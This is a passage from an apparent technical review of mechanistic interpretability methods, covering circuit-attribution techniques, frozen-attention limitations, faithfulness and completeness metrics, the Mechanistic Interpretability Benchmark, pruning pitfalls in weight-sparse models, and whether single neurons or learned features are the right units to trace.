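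RelP does no better than plain attribution patching on one measure from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a broader set of tasks for comparing methods that find circuits among attention heads and whole MLPs. The measure is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. In Arora and colleagues' own results for Llama 3.1, both methods average 0.08, two versions of integrated gradients average 0.10 and 0.16, and a random choice of edges gets 0.74. The benchmark checks whether the chosen parts work as a circuit, so a method can score many unimportant parts inaccurately and still do well. The evidence for RelP is stronger for neurons than for attention heads and whole MLPs.

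In September 2026, a method that learns its ranking of the model's parts took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard. The method, from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), starts with equal scores for all parts and improves them by training. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked parts running, and replaces the activity of the rest with activity from a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model is better at keeping its original answer. Because k keeps changing, the ranking has to work for both small and large circuits.

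Its leaderboard score was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes and treats higher as better, although a circuit that reproduced the model exactly would score about 1. At 5.6, the circuits exaggerated the model's preference for its answer more than fivefold on average. *Matryoshka Attribution* acknowledges that faithfulness can rise far above 1 and adds a second measure, on which small circuits score well if they give the right answer. On that measure, the method beats integrated gradients for some kinds of part and comes close behind it for others.

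The comparison does offer some support for RelP. Weak gradient methods disagreed with the learned ranking mainly about MLPs, and much less about attention heads. AttnLRP, which like RelP was developed from layer-wise relevance propagation, mostly agreed with the learned ranking. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found some of attribution patching's largest errors in the MLPs.

The learned method can't yet replace RelP for explaining one decision, because it produces a single ranking for a whole dataset of paired prompts, after training that can take thousands of steps. Its developers suggest training a second model to predict scores for individual examples, but leave that to future work.

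### What frozen attention hides

An attention head at the last token might put a weight of 0.7 on "Dallas" and 0.3 on another word. If it extracts a value of 10 from "Dallas" and 0 from the other word, it passes on 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. In the frozen model, all 7 is attributed to the information at "Dallas".

Suppose that a neuron at the last token had changed the head's query, and that without this neuron the weight on "Dallas" would have been only 0.2. The head would then have passed on 2 instead of 7. The neuron's score does not include this difference of 5, because the frozen model keeps the weight fixed at 0.7. The scores still add up to the target, so checking the total would not reveal that a cause is missing.

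The graph therefore shows what a head carried but not why it attended where it did. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same trade-off in its own circuits, where freezing makes the direct effects exact but leaves out any effect on attention. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend. A frozen trace could therefore show the name movers copying "Mary" but miss most of the steps that made them attend to that name.

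Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graphs use learned features from a cross-layer transcoder in place of neurons, but freeze attention in the same way. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally", the graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. This edge is accurate but leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model found "Sally" by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before.

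Another prompt asked what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B, and the graph traced that answer to the letter B in the question. A reviewer would learn nothing from it about how the model picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues write that frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

Freezing also limits how well a graph predicts the effects of changing the model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in their frozen model and in the real one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The gap grew over the following layers, more in the size of the effects than in their direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation, which RelP also uses, caused the gap, although their transcoder may have added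 errors too.

### Explaining where a head looks

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, work out why a head attended to a position. A head compares a query with a key to get an attention score, which it then turns into a weight. The score is a product of the streams at the two positions. If each stream is a sum of learned features, one can multiply out the product:

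attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + remaining terms

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the activities of features on the query and key sides, vᵢ and uⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent those features in the stream, and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The remaining terms cover constants and anything the features don't capture. Each term in the double sum measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the head's attention to that position. Fifty active features on each side give 2,500 pairs, so the researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

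They also need to know which heads to examine. An edge that crosses several layers can take many routes. With three layers of 32 heads each, there are 33³ = 35,937 routes, because the information can go through one head or none in each layer. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can then pass through only one layer of heads, so they can calculate every head's share of it.

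On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the key-side feature for names of aunts and uncles, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common aunt names instead. They had to intervene in about 3 to 10% of the heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

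The method makes the biggest difference on a question about the colour of a banana. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Generic features at "banana" fed both answers but didn't explain why the answers differed. The difference came from the attention heads, one set of which attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another set when it didn't. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

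Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. With a frozen-attention graph, a reviewer would have seen nearly the same explanation for two opposite answers.

On the World War II question, the method shows that the model picks the option it has marked as correct, but not how it determines that the war ended in 1945. The heads that find option B respond to a feature for correct answers. When the researchers suppressed this feature at B and added it at A or C, the model's choice shifted accordingly. They could not fully trace how the feature itself arose, because much of its input came from error nodes, which stand for activity that the learned features fail to reproduce.

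Kamath and colleagues list further limitations of the method. An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so a high score at one position matters only relative to the scores at other positions, and the method doesn't automatically find what kept the head from attending to those positions. The steps through the MLPs are no longer linear in their graphs, so those edges may hold only for the prompt being traced. The evidence comes from case studies in one model, and they don't count how often the method fails.

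In principle, the same multiplication works for neurons, since their outputs are also added to the stream. Arora and colleagues' procedure does not include this step.

Another approach is to replace both the attention layers and the MLPs with parts that are easier to read. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University calls the result a complete replacement model. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the attention part, Lorsa, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa has thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes one fixed list of numbers at varying strength, much as a neuron does, so it can be a node in the graph.

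Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on a public website for exploring language models, lets visitors draw these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Clicking an attention node shows the pairs of features that did most to direct its attention. Neuronpedia also has a version of the Dallas graph with attention nodes. The tool makes the missing information much easier to find, but it doesn't test whether the explanations are right. Replacing more of the model also creates more room for error. Kamath and colleagues tried replacing attention layers too, but errors built up from layer to layer and error nodes came to dominate the graphs, so they chose residual-stream features instead.

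*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* uses a method that stays closer to the original heads. It splits the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few components that people can interpret, such as categories of things. High attention then means that the query and key match on one of these components.

A more drastic option is to change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes retraining GPT-2 so that most of its attention weights are exactly zero. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the total attribution between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. But the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, so they help a reviewer only if that is the model people use.

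## How can one tell whether a traced circuit is what the model did?

RelP's scores add up to the target even when the trace omits a cause, so the sum is no evidence that a circuit is right. To test a circuit, researchers switch off parts of the original model and measure how much of the behaviour is left.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Suppose the task is to choose between "is" and "are", and m is the average logit difference in favour of the right verb. The test needs four values of m:

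| Parts left running | m |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 3.0 |
| None (all ablated) | 0.5 |
| Circuit alone | 2.75 |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.0 |

Arora and colleagues use two formulas that are common in the field:

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none)) = (2.75 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.90

completeness = (m(all but circuit) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none)) = (1.0 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.20

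The formulas subtract 0.5 because the model slightly favours the right verb even with every part ablated, and that preference doesn't come from the circuit. This circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90, meaning it keeps 90% of the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0.20, meaning the rest of the model can still produce 20% without it. Lower completeness is better, despite the name. The two scores needn't add up to 1, and their sum of 1.1 here suggests a little duplication between the circuit and the rest of the model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.90 and a completeness of 0.80 would be one of at least two ways the model can do the task.

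Both formulas average over prompts before dividing, which can hide failures. Suppose the whole model scores 3.0 on every prompt, while the circuit alone scores 5.5 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half. The circuit's average is 3.0, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though on half the prompts it does no better than a model with everything switched off. A reviewer examining one disputed decision needs to know which half it falls in.

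### Mean and zero ablation can disagree

In a hypothetical model, a score of 3.0 comes from two neurons. One has the same activity on every text and contributes 2.0. The other contributes 1.0 on the task's prompts and an average of 0 on ordinary text. The proposed circuit is the second neuron alone.

Under mean ablation, the first neuron still contributes 2.0, because its average is its usual value. The score with both neurons ablated is therefore 2.0, the circuit alone scores 3.0, and faithfulness is (3.0 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 1. Under zero ablation, the first neuron contributes nothing, so the score with both ablated is 0, the circuit alone scores 1.0, and faithfulness is 1.0 / 3.0 = 0.33.

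Both results are valid. Mean ablation shows what the model does differently on these prompts, while zero ablation also includes the constant activity that the answer depends on. The mean also depends on which text researchers average over. If they use the task's own prompts, and every prompt is about people, the average still carries that information. The circuit can then leave out the parts that detect people without scoring worse.

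A third option is to replace each part's activity with its activity on a contrasting prompt, as in activation patching. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for circuit research, warns that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of the methods that find circuits. But when Arora and colleagues repeated their unpaired grammar tests with zero ablation, RelP still beat integrated gradients. Even so, a faithfulness score means little unless the researchers also report how they ablated the rest of the model.

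### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes these choices in advance so that researchers can compare methods. It uses four tasks: indirect-object sentences, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. Its four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Everything outside the circuit gets its activity from a fixed contrasting prompt. Another part of the benchmark, not about circuits, tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a given concept.

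Each method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark uses that ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections up to the whole model. It then plots faithfulness against size. The performance score is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The distance score is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues recommend the performance score for finding parts that help with a task, and the distance score for explaining everything the model does, including the parts that make the right answer less likely.

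A reviewer will usually want the second. The best distance scores for Llama 3.1, among the methods that Mueller and colleagues and Arora and colleagues list, are these:

| Task | Best method | Random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object sentences | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Colour questions | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Science, easy | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Science, challenge | 0.15 | 0.74 |

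The best methods do far better than chance in every case, but they do worst on the most realistic questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the benchmark's organisers ran in late 2025. The gains came from averaging the scores of several methods and from discarding edges whose scores changed sign when the researchers resampled the training prompts. On indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small, the best entries had a distance of 0.02, about the same as the earlier baselines.

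*Matryoshka Attribution* has the highest performance score, 5.6, but its circuits exaggerate the model's preference. Performance and distance can rank methods in opposite orders. On Llama's colour questions, a method that scores whole nodes with integrated gradients has a performance score of 1.87 and a distance of 0.33. Plain attribution patching on edges has a lower performance score, 1.00, but its distance is 0.09, so its circuits behave much more like the model.

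The distance score also measures little about small circuits, which are the only ones a person could read. It is an area over all circuit sizes, so circuits with more than half of the model's edges make up half of it, and those with less than 1% make up less than a hundredth. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 1% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards would score about 0.01, as good as the best result in the table. A random choice of edges scores about 0.75, as one would expect if circuits with half the model's edges recovered nothing.

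High faithfulness doesn't prove that a method found the right parts. To check the parts directly, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve indirect-object sentences using a known circuit, then measured how well each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Exact patching, which tests each edge by experiment instead of estimating its effect, scored 0.28, while random edges scored 0.44.

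Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching performed worse because they ran it on fewer examples and because it tests edges one at a time. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how testing one part at a time can fail inside a single attention head. Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between two positions that hold the same information. Blocking one position shifts its weight to the other, because the head's weights must sum to 1, so the output stays the same. Each position looks irrelevant on its own, although blocking both would change the answer. The paper's method estimates the effect of changing several parts together, and it had the best result on the benchmark when it was published.

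The benchmark only tests whether a method finds the right place in the model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly begun to build benchmarks for explanations of what a circuit's parts do.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Some researchers have tried to make circuits easier to find by changing how they train the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries, until about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which discouraged the model from spreading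 one concept over many neurons.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they attached an on-off switch to every node and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. They held switched-off nodes at their average activity over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right token.

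Gao and colleagues found that circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The whole circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues tested whether such circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. When they removed the circuits and left everything else running, performance dropped sharply.

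Gao and colleagues' best evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If the model works this way, stray open brackets in a comment should raise the average and make it close a flat list with two brackets, while a very long nested list should dilute the average and make it use only one. They tested both inputs, and the model made both predicted errors. The long list also caused the error in the full model before pruning and in dense models of similar ability.

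Sparse models have clearer circuits, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they have had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Interpreting the circuits is also slow, and each of the three they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day.

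Reviewers have to judge the dense model that people use, so Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators between the two at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the quotation-mark signal from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, it became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, and they call these results preliminary.

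### Four signs that the pruned circuits were wrong

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work in February 2026 with sparse models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and on the third the advantage was weaker. The circuits looked readable, but four further experiments suggested that the pruned circuits did something the original model didn't.

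One experiment compared a real task with a nonsense version of it. The real task was to continue "when Rita went home," with "she", and to use "he" after a man's name. The nonsense version replaced "she" with "when" and "he" with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these nonsense answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find, but 30 is still small for something the model never learned to do. The pruned model's low loss shows only that it can do the task. Running the whole model on the same nonsense prompts, as the faithfulness formula requires, should expose this kind of error.

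The researcher also compared attention before and after pruning. In the original model, one head attended from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit for pronouns, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because the only nodes left for the head to read from were active on names and almost inactive on other tokens. An explanation based on this circuit would leave out how the original model finds the name.

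Some nodes behaved differently after pruning. One responded negatively to women's names in the pruned circuit but positively to men's names in the original model. Another seemed to detect questions in the pruned circuit, but in the original model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. If a researcher labels a node from its activity in the pruned circuit, the label may be wrong for the original model that people use.

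The last experiment is the most worrying for a reviewer. Its prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right continuation was the pronoun for the first person, "him". All the prompts used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The researcher ran the pruning from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, as would be expected if they used the second name. The original model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Checking faithfulness on more mixed pairs would not have revealed the problem.

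One likely cause is that pruning searches for any deletions that give the right answer. Suppose deleting one node lowers the score by 2 and deleting another raises it by 2. Pruning can delete both without affecting the score, and the circuit will then omit two nodes that matter. Another researcher proposed a stricter test that ablates random or adversarially chosen sets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes. Ablating only one of the two nodes would move the score by 2 and expose the omission.

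The rescaling of the residual stream, which explains some self-repair, can also help a pruned circuit match the model's output through a different computation. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in one model and worse in another, so it is not a complete fix.

In the discussion of these results, one reader objected to the general worry that pruning can find working circuits even in random networks. He argued that anyone who searches through enough scrap metal will eventually find a usable screw, and that this doesn't make real screws uninformative. He was thinking of a known result about small networks hidden inside larger random ones, but withdrew the comparison when the replication's author pointed out that those small networks are trained, unlike the ones behind the worry.

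There are better reasons for caution about the replication. It mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the original work's mean ablation, and its author thinks in hindsight that mean ablation might have been more faithful. It covers three easy tasks. Its criticism also applies only to the pruning, so whether sparse training is worthwhile remains open. Gao and colleagues had themselves written that mean ablation is an imperfect measure and that full confidence would need a stricter test. The criticism does little to weaken the bracket predictions, because the long-list trick worked on the unpruned model.

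According to the replication, attribution graphs are likely to be more faithful, because a method that keeps the highest-scoring neurons doesn't search for deletions that happen to cancel out. That seems right for RelP, but nobody had checked it in this way. The worry about canceling deletions applies more directly to methods that train their choice of parts to preserve the answer, as *Matryoshka Attribution* does.

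### Random networks and rival circuits

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had made many statistical comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, citing studies in which standard methods, including methods for finding circuits, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

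In one of the paper's own experiments, simple classifiers used the internal activity of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They did much better than chance at every layer, but not reliably better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words themselves already carry much of the information, and random layers pass some of it along. In a test with parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model gave clearly better results than the random copies.

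These experiments test whether information is present in a model, so they are only indirect evidence about circuits. For circuits, the paper relies on earlier exhaustive searches of very small networks, which found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour.

It uses a tiny model to explain how this can happen. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating a node sets it to 0. With B ablated, the circuit containing only A still reproduces the model's output perfectly, and so does the circuit containing only B when A is ablated. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. In statistical terms, the circuit is not identifiable, which means that more than one circuit fits the evidence.

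The circuit containing only A has a completeness of 1, the worst possible value, because B still produces the whole behaviour when A is removed. *The Dead Salmons* suggests a different test, which is to set B to 1 while the input is 0. The real model then outputs 1, but the circuit containing only A predicts 0. The same test on A rules out the circuit containing only B, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. In a large model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, and the paper treats this as an open problem.

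Its practical proposal is to run the same analysis on systems that lack the supposed mechanism. These can be copies of the model with random weights throughout or in one block, partly trained versions, or the original model with shuffled labels. The nonsense pronoun task is close to the last of these. If B is the number of such comparisons,

p = (1 + number of comparisons that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

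If none of 20 randomised copies of the model yields as good a circuit, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This test compares the circuit only with those from random weights, so a small p is no evidence against a rival circuit in the trained model. The paper therefore also recommends that researchers repeat the analysis with different prompts, random seeds and settings. If several circuits fit equally well, they should report all of them.

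Defenders of circuit research might reply that a network runs one particular computation, so there is a true answer to find. The paper doesn't dispute this, but argues that researchers need evidence that distinguishes the true answer from other possible answers.

The same ambiguity affects claims that two models share a circuit, which a reviewer might hear when a company updates its product. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer on short logic proofs and compared their circuits. The lists of each model's ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily when they broke ties by a fixed rule, but much less when they broke ties at random. A fixed rule can create overlap by itself, because if many heads have equal scores and the rule always picks the lowest-numbered ones, both lists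 will contain them. Overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, and sometimes close to chance.

### What a circuit report should include

A report should give results on prompts that the researchers did not use to find the circuit. Arora and colleagues chose their neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each grammar task and tested them on 40 other pairs. The benchmark's private test uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Some of the new prompts should also differ in kind, so that rival explanations predict different answers, as they did for the pairs of people with the same gender.

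A report on a traced circuit should compare the circuit with randomly chosen parts of the model, matched in number and type. If the method used training to select the circuit's parts, the report should also give the size of the circuit that the same method finds for a nonsense task.

A report on a circuit should give its faithfulness and completeness scores together, along with the ablation method and the text used to compute any averages. It should also show how much both scores vary between prompts and between repeated runs, since a reviewer can't tell from one average whether the circuit holds for the case in dispute.

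Finally, the researchers should write down a prediction and test it by steering the full model. For the Dallas question, they would predict that replacing Texas with California in the traced neurons changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". For comparison, they should change the same number of other neurons by the same amount. If those changes also make the model stop saying "Austin", losing that answer is weak evidence for the circuit. A switch to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence because it would be hard to get by accident.

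## Are single neurons the right parts to trace?

A circuit made of neurons can help a reviewer only if someone can describe what the neurons do. For years, most researchers doubted this was possible, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If that neuron scored highly in a circuit, a reader couldn't tell from its activity alone whether a cat or a car had mattered.

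### The case against neurons

Language models seemed harder to read than image models. In a 2022 article on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers from Anthropic and Harvard judged that neurons in large language models rarely match one clear concept. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, describes two 2023 results that seemed to support this view, though he disputes what they mean. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

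The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some concepts have to share neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a model may give each of its most important or frequent concepts its own neuron, while the others share the remaining neurons.

Two numbers can represent three concepts if the concepts are arrows 120 degrees apart, such as A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, we multiply each of the two numbers by the matching number in that concept's pair and add the products. When only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero then removes both errors. If A and B are present together, the reading for each is only 0.5, so the scheme works best when concepts rarely occur together.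 All three concepts change the first number, so someone who studied that number alone would find it polysemantic.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple stories and let only a few neurons in each MLP be active at a time, whereas OpenAI's weight-sparse models limit the connections. The neurons scored 43% higher on an automated interpretability test than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, and a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. The researchers then deliberately put the sparse MLP's concepts into superposition by compressing it into an ordinary dense one. This supports the usual explanation, at least in a very small model.

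A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a model has two neurons and two concepts, and stores one concept as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Choosing different axes would separate the concepts perfectly. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar case in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most, gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than its neurons did. This result shows that neurons can be the wrong axes to use, although AlexNet is a poor guide to today's language models.

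### Learned features and what they cost

These problems led many researchers to replace neurons with learned features. In their survey, Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean any structure in a model's activity that matches a human concept. A feature can be a direction across many neurons, or sometimes a curved surface.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions by taking a list x of the model's internal numbers, turning it into a much longer list f that is mostly zeros, and rebuilding x from f:

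f = g(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₁

Here g is a nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero, and each entry of f is the activity of one learned feature. In a common version, training adjusts the W's and b's to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ

The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder has to describe each x with few features. Training also limits the size of the entries in W₂, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W₂ to compensate. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction. Researchers then try to label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

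A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, while a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the output from that same output, as *DifFRACT* (2026) explains. The transcoder can therefore replace the MLP in a trace, and researchers can calculate how a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a concept that the model carries through ten layers may need one node in the graph instead of ten.

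In an image generator, *DifFRACT* found that transcoders matched or slightly outperformed sparse autoencoders in all six comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues compared each method's directions with the known neurons of their sparse model, and the transcoder's directions had a 52.6% higher cosine similarity to those neurons than the autoencoder's did. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that published comparisons rank the two methods differently, and that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the alternatives.

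Learned features also take a lot of training. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) used about 1.6 billion samples of activity to train a transcoder for a model trained on only 98 million tokens. Arora and colleagues add that using learned features to follow a model through its training is difficult without still more computation. A company that updates its model faces a similar problem, because the old features may fit the new version badly.

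The reconstruction is never exact. If an MLP adds 10 to a logit and its transcoder adds only 9, the remaining 1 goes into an error node. A tracing method can measure how the error node affects the answer, but nobody can label it. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate is rough and old, but tracing a circuit with sparse autoencoders requires them at many layers, so the errors can build up.

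Learned features can also be polysemantic or incomplete. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder breaks one feature into several narrower ones, so it is unclear which version the model itself uses. In absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature responds instead. A feature for words beginning with S might respond to "sand" and "silver" but not to "snake", if "snake" has its own feature. The general feature's label would then seem correct but be wrong for some words.

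*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. They read from the same direction as the neuron, write to the same direction, and are active at the same times. The other features varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, so two people who each trained a transcoder on the same model could give a reviewer different explanations of one decision. Together, those features also did not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. However, they did represent many interpretable concepts that no neuron in the MLP writes, so giving up learned features has a drawback too.

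### Grammar with 200 neurons

An experiment on grammar had seemed to show that circuits need learned features. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M, a very small model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, about 100 learned features explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The circuits that Marks and colleagues actually interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, according to the same survey.

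Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the wrong numbers for the neurons. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes a list of 4,096 numbers, and the output projection adds up these lists. Earlier studies measured after this step, so they treated entries in the total as neurons. One active neuron can change almost all 4,096 entries, and a circuit would then need thousands of entries to preserve that neuron's effect.

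Arora and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why meaning might line up with neurons before the projection but not with entries after it. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the model's output depends on which neuron carries what. After the projection, one could in principle rotate all the axes of the stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match, without changing the model's answers.

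They tested the idea with four kinds of unfinished sentence. The simplest were like "The parents", which should continue with "are". Others put a second noun between the subject and the missing verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars" (have) or "The athlete that the managers like" (does). They compared seven ways to divide up the model. Three used sparse autoencoders from a public collection called Llama Scope, with eight times as many features as there are entries in the residual stream. The other four used the neurons before the projection and the plain entries of the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. The autoencoder circuits could include error nodes if they scored highly enough.

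When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients as the scoring method, reading neurons before the projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller than reading the MLP outputs after it. The autoencoders still did somewhat better, but that advantage disappeared with RelP. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on sentences that had not been used to find the circuit. Neurons also worked well when the tracing method received only the original sentences, without a contrasting version of each. The conclusions held in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

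The test shows that a small set of neurons can control a simple choice about as well as a small set of autoencoder features. The 200 neurons are about 0.04% of the model's 458,752. But the circuits contained only neurons, so the attention heads, which move the subject's number to the verb, kept running. The test also didn't include transcoders. Nobody had to interpret the 200 neurons, so the experiment doesn't show whether they are readable.

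### Can one say what a neuron does?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire took up that question in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models are readable. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP consists of many small MLPs called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and in this model one shared expert also runs for every token.

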